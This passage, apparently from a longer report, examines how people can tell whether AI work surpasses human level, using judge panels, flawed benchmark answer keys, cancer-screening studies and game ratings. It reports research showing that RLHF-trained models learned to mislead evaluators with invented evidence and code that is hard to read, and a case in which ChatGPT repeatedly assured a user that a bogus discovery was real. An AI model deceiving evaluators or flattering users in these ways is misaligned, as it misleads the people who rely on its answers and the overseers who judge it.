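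In *The Indian Mathematician Ramanujan* (1937), Hardy described how he had read the letter. He already knew some of the formulas and could prove others, though with more trouble than he had expected. A third group, about infinite continued fractions, "defeated me completely". He argued that these had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. That argument is weak by itself, and weaker now that a language model can produce impressive formulas on request.

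But Hardy had better evidence than his impression. For the formulas he knew or could prove, he had the right answers from another source, and Ramanujan's matched. Even the formulas he could not prove were open to a partial check. One of them states that

1 / (1 + e^(−2π) / (1 + e^(−4π) / (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) × e^(2π/5).

Anyone with a table of logarithms and some patience can work out both sides, and each comes to 0.998136. A made-up formula would hardly ever agree to six decimal places, although such agreement is not a proof. Checking of this kind also let Hardy establish that several of Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were false.

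Hardy's success in recognising Ramanujan therefore owes a good deal to his subject, mathematics. A poem or a plan for a city's economy can't be checked in the same way. His success is also a single case, remembered because it succeeded, and nobody knows how many equally good letters were thrown away.

### Work that only looks excellent

Judges also err in the other direction. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language technology researchers, some to write research ideas and others to review them. The reviewers rated an AI system's ideas as more novel than people's, without knowing which were which. In a second experiment, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned ideas to 43 experts, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other researchers then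 reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

Scores for the AI's ideas fell further than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI's early lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures. The second set of scores is still opinion, but it is based on experiments that had been run. The system was built on a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how good AI ideas are now. It is better evidence about the reviewers, who had seen promise in written ideas that scored lower after a hundred hours of work.

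Training can make a model's errors harder for people to catch. Developers commonly train language models by having people rate answers and then making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of this training on two tasks with known answers, questions about long passages and programming problems. After training, human evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The rate at which the evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the passages and 18% for the programs. Some of the new answers supported a false claim with invented evidence from the passage, and some of the programs were harder to read, which made their faults harder to find. The models are old by now and the evaluators had only three to ten minutes for each answer, but any training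 on a judge's approval rewards whatever wins approval, whether or not it is correct.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 studies, notes that evaluators often thought AI-written application statements and manuscripts were better than human ones. Ramos concludes from this that polished writing should no longer be treated as a sign of quality.

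People are also biased towards believing claims. Dunning, in his talk with Patton, describes an experiment in which one group saw a set of scientific headlines and another saw the same headlines with their claims reversed. Without a bias, the shares of people calling each version true would average 50%, but the average was well above that. People who knew more science were somewhat better at picking out true headlines, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. An evaluator who worries about false alarms should look for judges who are good at rejecting false claims.

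The New York Times article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) describes an extreme false alarm. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over the next three weeks and some 300 hours of conversation, the chatbot convinced him that they had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Brooks, who had no mathematical training, was suspicious and asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real. ChatGPT assured him that it was. He eventually described it to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance that it was real close to zero.

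Brooks's mistake was to use the author of the work as its judge. He asked the right question repeatedly, but every answer came from the same conversation, so fifty assurances were little more evidence than one. Most of the experts he wrote to did not reply. They were right to ignore him, but Hardy's colleagues had also ignored Ramanujan, whose work was excellent.

### Why most flagged work is ordinary

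Ignoring such letters is reasonable because extraordinary work is rare. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is extraordinary, and a panel of judges flags 80% of the extraordinary outputs and 2% of the others. Most people would call this a good panel.

Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are extraordinary and the panel flags 80 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998. So there are 2,078 flagged outputs and only 80 of them, about 4%, are extraordinary. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are extraordinary, h the share of those that the panel flags, and f the share of the rest that it flags, the chance that a flagged output is extraordinary is

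ph / (ph + (1 − p)f).

The panel is still useful for choosing which outputs to test. An evaluator who tests only the flagged outputs finds one extraordinary output in every 26 tests instead of one in every 1,000, but misses a fifth of the extraordinary outputs. Since most flagged outputs are not extraordinary, a flag alone does not justify announcing a discovery.

Improving h, the share of extraordinary outputs the panel catches, hardly helps. A panel that caught all of them would still be wrong about 95% of the time when it flagged something. To be right half the time with h at 80%, the panel would have to cut its false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.08%. If a second panel of the same quality reviewed everything the first one flagged, and its errors were independent of the first panel's, 62% of what both flagged would be extraordinary. But a persuasive style that fooled the first panel would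 probably fool the second, so a different kind of check is usually more useful than further opinions.

The share of flagged moves that are extraordinary also depends on which system made them. If a system has already beaten every human player, perhaps 1 in 10 of its surprising moves is extraordinary, in which case 82% of the moves that the same panel flags will be extraordinary. Judges therefore have good reason to consider a system's record. But this can also lead them to overrate bad work from a system with a reputation for brilliance, so an evaluator who wants to know what judges can recognise from the work alone has to hide the record from them.

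### Testing the panel

Before a panel judges a system's work, an evaluator can test the panel on work whose quality is already known from another source. In chess or Go, a strong program can grade the moves. In other fields, the evaluator might use forecasts whose outcomes are known, experiments that other laboratories have tried to repeat, or computer-checked proofs mixed with copies that contain one false step. The judges must not have seen the items before or learned their outcomes.

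Forum AI, a company that builds automated graders from expert opinion, already screens judges in a similar way. According to its paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), candidates for its panels first work through ambiguous cases and cases that have already been scored. The company uses these to see how carefully candidates reason, and does not require their answers to match the scores. That suits its purpose, since experts also set the standard that its graders have to meet. An evaluator who wants to find work better than the experts' own, however, needs scores from outside the panel's profession, because otherwise the test would reward judges for sharing the profession's mistakes.

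The planted items should include excellent work that looks strange, ordinary work, and polished work that is wrong. If the panel will see the system's explanations, the planted items need explanations too, including persuasive ones for the wrong items. Explanations can help or mislead judges. Kahneman and Klein's chess players could see a star player's idea when someone led them through it, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators followed a model's reasoning to the wrong answer. Comparing the panel's results with and without explanations shows which effect is stronger for these judges. Giving the judges AI help also changes the panel, so the evaluator would have to run the test again.

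Judges often cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text, so authorship is fairly easy to hide. Of the 24 results on written text that Ramos collected, only two showed people telling AI writing from human writing clearly better than chance. For documents that evaluators use to judge an author's competence, such as application statements and manuscripts, average accuracy was 58%. However, two experienced raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. The evaluator should therefore put all the work into the same format, ask the judges to guess who wrote each item, and look separately at the items where they guessed right.

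Agreement among the judges is the next thing to measure. A common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the ratio of the judges' actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when the judges agree no more than they would by chance. Goldfarb and colleagues report values between 0.69 and 0.83 for experts assessing the sources and neutrality of AI answers about the news. Low agreement means at least some of the judges are wrong, and it limits how well any system can score against them. High agreement is harder to interpret because judges can share an error.

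The evaluator should also show each judge some items twice. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* describes Weiss and Shanteau's proposal for recognising expertise by consistency when nobody can establish the right answer. On their account, an expert treats like cases alike and unlike cases differently. A judge who gives the same essay an 8 on Monday and a 4 on Friday fails this test. Passing it doesn't show that a judge recognises quality, because a judge who grades essays by length would also pass.

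The evaluator most needs to know the highest level of quality at which the panel can still tell better work from worse. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a related problem with tests of AI systems, where a question separates two systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability. If the question is far too easy or far too hard, both systems get the same result. Judges, too, can probably distinguish between items only within a certain range of quality. The evaluator can find this range by giving them pairs of items at rising levels of quality and asking which item in each pair is better.

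Suppose a panel of good club players, with chess ratings around 2,000, compares the play of pairs of programs of known strength without seeing who won. The panel judges 200 pairs at each level, and the programs in each pair are 400 rating points apart, so the stronger would score about 91% against the weaker. The results below are invented to show how to read such a test.

| Ratings of the two programs | Panel picks the stronger program | Two judges make the same choice |
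|---|---|---|
| 1,200 and 1,600 | 91% | 85% |
| 1,600 and 2,000 | 78% | 68% |
| 2,000 and 2,400 | 61% | 57% |
| 2,400 and 2,800 | 52% | 66% |
| 2,800 and 3,200 | 49% | 74% |

With 200 pairs, chance can easily move a result by 7 points in either direction, so the 61% is evidence of some skill, while the 52% and 49% are consistent with guessing. This panel can rank players up to somewhat above its own level. If it later reports that two much stronger programs are equally good, that is no evidence of how they compare.

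Agreement among these judges falls and then rises again. At the highest level they usually make the same choice, perhaps because they all like bold sacrifices, but their choices are unrelated to strength. An evaluator who measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the panel was working well at that level. The panel's accuracy could also drop far below 50%, as it would for radiologists who mark a program down for each tumour it reports that they cannot see. Accuracy that low would show that the judges can tell the two kinds of work apart but prefer the worse one.

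An evaluator needs about 150 pairs at that level for a reasonable chance of detecting a panel that is right 60% of the time. Measuring false alarms takes far more items. To be 95% sure that a panel's false alarm rate is below the 0.08% in the earlier example, an evaluator would have to show it about 3,750 ordinary items without a single false alarm. Busy experts will not judge that many, so in practice evaluators can establish that a panel's false alarms are uncommon, but not that they are rare enough to rely on its flags without other evidence.

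In many fields, no work is established as being above the human level, so an evaluator has none to plant among the work being judged. The only option is to test less expert judges. For example, doctoral students and undergraduates could separately rank work by professors in their field, using cases where later results have shown which work was sound. If each group's rankings fall to chance when the work is about the same distance above the group's own level, professors' rankings will probably also fall to chance at that distance above theirs. This estimate assumes that a step up means the same thing at every level, and nobody has yet measured the size of the steps above the best human work.

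## Scoring a system against human answers when it may be better than they are

Most evaluators mark the system against an answer key that people wrote in advance, which is faster, cheaper and more consistent than convening a panel for every test. The people who wrote the key may have been more careful than any panel, but whatever mistakes they made are now part of the test.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answer key is right on 94 of them. A perfect system loses marks, as with the grandmasters' grades in chess, and scores 94, while one that copies the key's six mistakes scores 100. A system can only score above 94 by repeating some of those mistakes, so one that scores 97 has at least three answers wrong.

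Lower scores are ambiguous too. A system that scores 90 may have only 84 correct answers, if it matched all six mistakes in the human answers, or as many as 96, if it was right on all six. For a score of 80 the range is 74 to 86, so the system that scored 80 could be the better one.

Six mistakes in the human answers hardly matter when systems get half the questions wrong, but they matter a great deal once the best systems make only about six mistakes themselves.

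### How many answers are wrong

Error rates in answer keys vary widely between tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper introducing an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets are wrong on average. It also reports that errors in the key limit the achievable score on one Arabic knowledge test to about 96%, and its own audit removed 935 of the 15,675 questions in another. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the answers in two sets that test translation from English into formal logic, and correcting them changed the scores of language models by up to 23 points.

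Many of the mistakes are simple. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that many answers in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, treat percentage changes as linear. By that reasoning, a car that loses 10% of its value each year has lost 20% after two years, when it has lost 19%.

Marking can also fail when the answer key is right. In a physics problem about a rope around three balls, the key gives the tension as √6P/18. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal, but the marking program gave it zero. The example comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which physicists reviewed answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the benchmark or the marking program in 148 of 152 cases, and the model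 in four. When they kept only 116 of the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

To save work, the physicists reviewed questions from these four benchmarks only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed them on every attempt. The audit could therefore find mistakes that lowered the model's score, but not ones that raised it. Removing 86 questions that a model nearly always fails would also, by itself, raise its score by about this much. The audit is strong evidence that most of the apparent failures were not caused by errors in the model's physics, but the corrected score is probably somewhat too high.

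*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a more balanced audit, of 612 medical exam questions. Most were questions that leading models disagreed about or that all twelve models had missed, but the researchers mixed in 60 that every model had answered correctly. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did not know which were which. A second reviewer then tried to defend the published key against each objection, and 125 objections survived. On 94 of the questions that every model had missed, at least eight of the twelve gave the same supposedly wrong answer, and the audit found fault with 59 of these questions. Removing all 125 disputed questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. An AI auditor may share the other models' mistakes, however, and doctors have not yet reviewed the results.

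Some questions have no single right answer. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, corrected a test of which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. AI models picked out suspicious items, three lexicographers reviewed each one independently, and at least two had to agree. The process changed 211 answers and removed 56 items. On the hard items, the lexicographers' agreement was only 0.537, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement rose when Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings. Some of the distinctions that divided the lexicographers may therefore not exist, and where they don't, no system can pick the right meaning more reliably than the experts.

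### Comparing a system with people without knowing the right answers

If a system is better than every available expert, an evaluator may have nobody who can spot errors in the answer key and correct them. But if several people have answered the same questions independently, how much they disagree puts an upper limit on how accurate they can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) turned this into a test for tasks with a fixed set of possible answers.

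Let aᵢ be the true accuracy of annotator i, which nobody knows, and let pᵢⱼ be the share of items on which annotators i and j give the same answer, which anyone can count. Two annotators always agree when both are right. The method assumes that when one annotator is right about an item, any other annotator is at least as likely to be right about it as usual. That is plausible, since some items are easier than others. It follows that both are right on at least aᵢaⱼ of the items, so pᵢⱼ is at least aᵢaⱼ. Averaging over all K² pairs of K annotators, including each annotator paired with themselves, gives

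(average accuracy)² = (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ ≤ (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ = U².

The average annotator's true accuracy is therefore at most U, the square root of the average agreement.

The evaluator also needs a lower bound on the system's accuracy. To get one, the evaluator pools the annotators' answers, for example by majority vote, and measures L, the share of items on which the system agrees with the pooled answer. This is an ordinary benchmark score, marked against pooled human answers. When the pooled answer is wrong, L counts the system as right if it repeats the mistake and as wrong if it gives the correct answer. The second assumption is that, on these items, the system gives the correct answer at least as often as it repeats the pool's mistake. If so, its true accuracy is at least L.

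If L is above U, the system is more accurate than the average annotator, and we can show this without knowing any of the correct answers.

U counts each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always perfect, so it is inflated when there are only a few annotators. Xu and colleagues also use an approximated U that leaves these self-pairs out. It is usually closer to the annotators' true average accuracy, but it isn't a guaranteed upper limit. Suppose one annotator is always right about yes/no questions and another tosses a coin. They agree half the time, so the approximated U is √0.5, or about 0.71, which is below their average accuracy of 0.75. The strict U is about 0.87.

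Xu and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers they knew. They generated 100 pictures of coloured objects and asked ten people which colour was the most common, then did the same for shapes. The average person was right 84% of the time about colours and 54% about shapes. Both assumptions held, and the bounds were on the correct side of the true accuracies. They needed more than four annotators to certify their stronger model on colours and more than six on shapes.

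They then applied it to a language task in which the system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people had labelled each of the 10,000 test items. A 2020 model called SemBERT agreed with the pooled labels on 91.9% of them, so L was 0.919, while the approximated U was 0.879.

Those figures come from a sample of items, so they could be off by chance. To allow for this, let t be the amount by which U² may be too low and s the amount by which L may be too high, chosen so that L − s = √(U² + t). With N items, the confidence that the system really is better is at least

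1 − exp(−2Nt²) − exp(−2Ns²).

Xu and colleagues set t to half the gap between L and U, which is 0.020. That leaves about 0.029 for s. The first exponential is then exp(−8), or about 0.0003, and the second is negligible, so the confidence is 0.9997.

This number is weaker evidence than it looks. The strict U for the same data was 0.904, which is still below L but gives a confidence of no more than about 0.71. The formula also accounts only for chance in which items were sampled. It does not account for whether the two assumptions hold, and nobody could check them for this task. The result is best read as historical evidence that, by 2020, a model was probably better than the average paid annotator at one narrow language task.

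### How the method misses a perfect system

Suppose three annotators answer yes/no questions, each is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the items. The approximated U is √0.625, or about 0.79.

The majority answer of the three annotators is right 84.4% of the time. A perfect system therefore scores 0.844 against the majority, which is above 0.79, so the evaluator certifies it. Against one annotator's answers, the same system scores only 0.75, and the evaluator does not certify it.

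Even the first result depends on the approximation, because the strict U for three annotators is 0.866. With five annotators of the same quality, the strict U falls to 0.837 and the majority's accuracy rises to 0.896, so a perfect system passes under either the strict or the approximate U.

A very good but imperfect system can still fail certification. With three annotators, a system that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to theirs scores 0.775 against the majority. That is below even the approximated U, although the system makes fewer than half as many mistakes as any annotator. It would have to be right more than 92% of the time to pass. Failing certification is therefore very weak evidence that a system is no better than people.

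### When the system makes people's mistakes

Passing the test also has limited meaning, because it compares the system with the average annotator. If four annotators are right 70% of the time and a fifth is right 95% of the time, the average is 75%. A system that is right 85% of the time beats that average but is still much worse than the best annotator. The method doesn't identify the best annotator, so it can't show that a system is better than the best expert.

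The second assumption can also fail, and then the method can certify a system that is worse than the average person. Suppose a large group of people answers 100 yes/no questions, and 20 of the questions contain a trap that fools 70% of the people. On the other 80, each person is right 90% of the time. The system gets all 20 trap questions wrong and 72 of the other 80 right.

| | 20 questions with a trap | 80 ordinary questions | Total |
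|---|---|---|---|
| Average person is right | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Majority is right | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| System is right | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| System agrees with the majority | 20 | 72 | 92 |

Average agreement between people is about 77%, so U is 0.88. L is 0.92, so the evaluator certifies the system as better than the average person, although it is six points worse. People's answers satisfy the first assumption. The system violates the second, because it gives the same wrong answer as the majority wherever the majority is wrong.

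Training on human labels is an obvious way to produce such a system. SemBERT, for one, learned its task from other examples in the collection that Xu and colleagues used to test it. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) gives some idea of the effect in ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs. After its authors relabelled the test images from scratch, scores rose by 5 to 6% for models trained broadly on images and text, and by at most 1.2% for models trained on labelled images. One likely reason is that the second group had learned some of the original labelling mistakes and lost marks for them under the new key. (The relabelling used agreement between models to judge the quality of labels, which could also favour some kinds of model over others.)

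Xu and colleagues recommend getting the true answers to a small set of items, where possible, to check the assumptions. The most useful items are those where the pooled answer turns out to be wrong. If the system is usually right on those, its score against the pooled answers is a reasonable lower bound on its true accuracy. If it usually repeats the mistake, that score may be too high.

### Scans that people read as clear

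In medicine, a patient's later illness can reveal a correct answer that no one reading the scan had at the time. Several groups have now gone back and compared programs' readings with what happened to the patients, which Manheim doubted anyone would do.

*Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (Mukherjee et al., 2026) tested a program called REDMOD on abdominal CT scans that radiologists had originally read as showing no sign of pancreatic cancer. The test set contained scans from 63 people who were later diagnosed with the disease and 430 who were not. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* reports that at least three years of follow-up confirmed the 430 were free of cancer. REDMOD flagged 73% of the scans from people who were later diagnosed, typically well over a year before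 their diagnosis. Two radiologists who read the same scans without its help caught 39% on average.

REDMOD also flagged about 19% of the people who stayed healthy. In this test set, it produced roughly 46 correct flags and 81 false alarms. One in eight people in the set later developed cancer, a far higher share than in any real clinic. If the share were one in 100, the same error rates would give about 73 correct flags and 1,870 false alarms for every 10,000 people, so fewer than 4% of the flags would be right.

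The false alarms complicate the comparison with radiologists, because anyone can catch more cancers by flagging more scans. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*, the radiologists raised fewer false alarms than REDMOD in some comparisons. But flagging extra scans at random would not raise their detection rate to REDMOD's. A radiologist who caught 39% of the cancers with no false alarms, then flagged a random 19% of the remaining scans, would catch only about 50%. Radiologists who flagged anything slightly odd might do better than that, but nobody tested this.

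The human baseline was also modest. Hall (2026), in *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection*, notes that the two radiologists had three years of experience after their residency. Across the whole study, the future patients had an average age of 69, against 64 for the healthy group, according to BMJ Group, which publishes the journal. Some of what REDMOD detects could therefore be age. There is good evidence that these scans contain information the two radiologists did not use, but much weaker evidence that the best pancreatic specialists could not have used it.

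*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial program on mammograms from about a million past breast screening examinations in Norway, where two radiologists had read each one. In 1,812 cases, the screening missed a cancer that doctors diagnosed later, usually within two years. The program had put 344 of these cases among the 3% of examinations it rated most suspicious, and both radiologists had scored 226 of those 344 as negative.

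That 3% amounts to about 30,500 examinations, of which 5,215 involved a cancer found at screening or diagnosed later. The other 25,300 or so, 83% of the flags, were apparently false alarms. The radiologists called women back after a similar number of examinations, 32,840, and found 5,977 cancers. On these figures the program did worse than two radiologists working together, though it caught some cancers they missed.

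The comparison favours the radiologists, however, because women had further tests straight away when the radiologists suspected a cancer. A cancer that only the program would have suspected counted only if it was diagnosed within the period the researchers checked. Some of the 25,300 false alarms may be cancers that took longer to appear, so later diagnosis is an incomplete answer key, though a better one than the original reading.

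It is also unclear how many of the 226 cancers were invisible to people and how many the radiologists had overlooked. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, made this distinction for 119 Swiss mammograms from women who had a cancer diagnosed between screenings. They mixed these with 90 normal mammograms and had three experienced radiologists read them again. The radiologists found grounds for further tests in 37 of the 119. A different AI program gave a score of 50 or more, out of 100, to 51% of those 37 but to only 13.4% of the other 82.

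The manufacturer's figure for women without breast cancer is also 13.4%. In the numbers Subelack and colleagues report, then, the program flagged women whose cancers people cannot see no more often than healthy women. They still conclude that it can identify some of these cancers, and with only 82 cases, the study could have missed a small real effect. The study shows more firmly that the program caught many cancers that radiologists could have seen but missed. This makes the program useful, but it doesn't show that it can detect cancers radiologists cannot see.

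A program can also flag the right patient by luck, while marking the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* compared a program's marks with the places where 46 cancers later turned up. The program had marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, which covers patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, found that the program had located only 3 of 18 such cancers. An evaluator who counts every flagged patient who later falls ill as a success would credit these programs with cancers they had not found. REDMOD assesses the pancreas as a whole, so its developers are still investigating whether its signal comes from the place where the tumour later grows.

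To find cases where a program detected a disease before people could, researchers have to record its readings before anyone knows the outcomes, then follow the patients it cleared as carefully as those it flagged. If only flagged patients get extra tests, doctors will find more disease among them for that reason alone. The follow-up also has to be long. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined mammograms that two programs had both ranked in their most suspicious 5%, from women who then had two further clear screenings and no cancer for up to six years. That long without cancer is fairly strong evidence that the high rankings were false alarms. When radiologists reviewed 120 of these mammograms, around 70% of the marks were on calcium deposits alone, mostly of a kind that was less common among the cancers.

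The AI-PACED trial is designed to do this for REDMOD with new patients. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) says the trial enrols people at high risk, including many with newly diagnosed diabetes, scans them repeatedly, and tracks false alarms and patients' outcomes. Its doctors will have to decide what to do when the program flags a scan that looks normal. Breast and lung screening have standard next steps for a doubtful finding, but GI & Hepatology News reports that nobody has yet agreed on any for a pancreas that only the program finds suspicious.

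## Judging by results: contests, forecasts and practical outcomes

If a program flags a scan and doctors diagnose cancer two years later, people who can't read scans can still see that the warning was right. Many tasks produce results that people can check this way, often much sooner, and these results are the first place to look for superhuman ability. In a game, someone who understands almost nothing about how a stronger player plays can still predict that the stronger player will win.

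The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains this with a chess example in *Belief in Intelligence*. He is too weak at chess to tell Garry Kasparov's moves from those of an ordinary grandmaster. He would guess either player's next move by picking the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. He still expects Kasparov to beat the grandmaster, and a loss or a draw would count against that belief. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict that the drive will end at the airport without being able to predict the next turn.

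The visitor cannot tell a clever short cut from a wrong turn without knowing that the friend is heading for the airport.

Unpredictable moves alone are not evidence of strength. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky imagines a player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's moves. He would find this player as hard to predict as Kasparov, but it would play much worse because it would sometimes make a terrible move. One reader added that an opponent that chooses at random among all legal moves is also unpredictable, and anyone can expect to beat it.

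Results are good evidence only if people agree on the goal in advance, as chess players do, and nobody can improve their score by arguing. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, remarks that experts and language models share a talent for plausible self-justification. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts and waiting to see which came true. The experts did barely better than chance. There must also be enough trials to rule out luck, which is often the hardest condition to meet.

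### Measuring the size of a lead

Chess players measure strength with a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score | Points the weaker player can expect from 1,000 games |
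|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 240 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 1 |

The table shows why results against human opponents become uninformative when a program is much stronger than they are. Leaving draws aside, a champion who plays 100 games against a program 800 points stronger has a 37% chance of losing all of them. Against a program 1,200 points stronger, the chance is 90%. An evaluator cannot tell from a 100–0 score which program the champion was playing. The score sets a minimum for the program's lead but no upper limit. With 95% confidence, a program that wins all 100 games has an expected score of at least 0.97, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 points.

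Adding more people to the human side does not solve this for long. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes an imaginary match in which all the world's chess grandmasters together choose one move a day against AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the game. Its author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the grandmasters won one. Nobody has played such a match. Leaving draws aside, the bet would be even if AlphaZero had a lead of about 860 points over the combined grandmasters. If the lead were 2,000 points, AlphaZero would almost certainly win all 100 games, and the match would not show how large the lead was.

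Handicaps, like the two stones KataGo gave Shin Jin-seo, keep human opponents useful for somewhat longer. After that, evaluators need a series of programs, each tested against the one before. Suppose program A scores 0.91 against the champion, B scores 0.91 against A, and C scores 0.91 against B. Each gap is worth 400 Elo points, so C is 1,200 points above the champion. A few hundred games are enough to measure each gap because no single match is extremely lopsided.

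A player's strength can vary with the opponent, although the ladder assumes that one number describes it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo by using a trick that another program had discovered. KataGo's rating was far above any human's at the time, and it was accurate for ordinary games. But a rating earned against machines that play similarly may not hold against an opponent who plays differently, so evaluators should still let people try to beat the top programs.

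### The Master games

At the end of December 2016, an anonymous account, first called Magister and later Master, began beating professional Go players online. By 4 January 2017 it had won 60 games and lost none. Its opponents included Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Players suspected within days that it was a machine. Gu Li, one of China's best-known professionals, offered 100,000 yuan to the first person to beat it. DeepMind then confirmed that the account was a new version of AlphaGo.

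The players did not have to understand Master's moves to see how strong it was. If the account had been exactly as good as its opponents, the chance of winning the first ten games would have been 1 in 1,024. On a server with thousands of accounts, somebody is likely to have a streak like that. But the chance of 20 straight wins is about 1 in a million, and the chance of 60 is about 1 in 10¹⁸.

The results showed that the account was stronger than its opponents, but people suspected a machine partly because it played about ten games a day with few breaks. A DeepMind employee who had entered only two games a week, under several names, might have kept the secret much longer, even though the opponents would have lost just as badly.

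AlphaGo's 60 wins in 60 games imply an expected score of at least 0.95, or a lead of about 500 Elo points over its average opponent. The games were fast, mostly with less than a minute per move, so the result shows how AlphaGo compares with professionals playing quickly. AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie in slower games in May 2017, which answered the objection that he might have done better with more time.

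### How many trials it takes

Master's lead was so large that a few days of games were enough. Small leads take far longer to detect. After n games between players of nearly equal strength, the measured win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. By the usual convention, a result counts as significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, which requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in all. If the stronger player's true win rate is 0.5 + g, the number of games needed is therefore about

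n = (2.8 × 0.5 / g)² = (1.4 / g)².

Distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50% takes about 200 games, and distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about 20,000. Two programs can play 20,000 games unattended, but a person playing five games a day would need eleven years.

Results in the world usually arrive more slowly than games. Professional investors measure their skill with the *information ratio*. This is the average amount by which they beat a benchmark each year, divided by the standard deviation of that amount from year to year. An investor who beats the market by 2 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has an information ratio of 0.5, which most of the profession would consider good. The strength of the evidence after T years is the t-value, which is expected to be

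t = 0.5 × √T.

This investor needs 16 years to reach a t-value of 2, roughly the usual threshold for significance. Even then, about half of all investors with the same skill would fall short through bad luck. They would need about 31 years to have an 80% chance of passing. By then the markets will have changed, and an AI system that traded in the first year will be long obsolete.

### Picking the best of many

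The calculations so far assume that the evaluator chose the contestant before seeing any results. But people usually hear about a forecaster or an investor because of an earlier success.

Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026) reports that a system from the London company Mantic beat all 676 entrants in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which people and machines estimate the probabilities of future events. If 676 equally skilled forecasters entered such a contest, luck alone would put about 17 of them far enough above average to look significant at the 5% level, and the winner would typically finish about three standard deviations above average. A score that high is therefore strong evidence of skill only if the evaluator picked that entrant before the contest, rather than because it won.

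A large number of entrants can also make a high rank look better than it is, because most entrants answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot, built on a Claude model, that came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 cup, which put it in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those, in the lower half.

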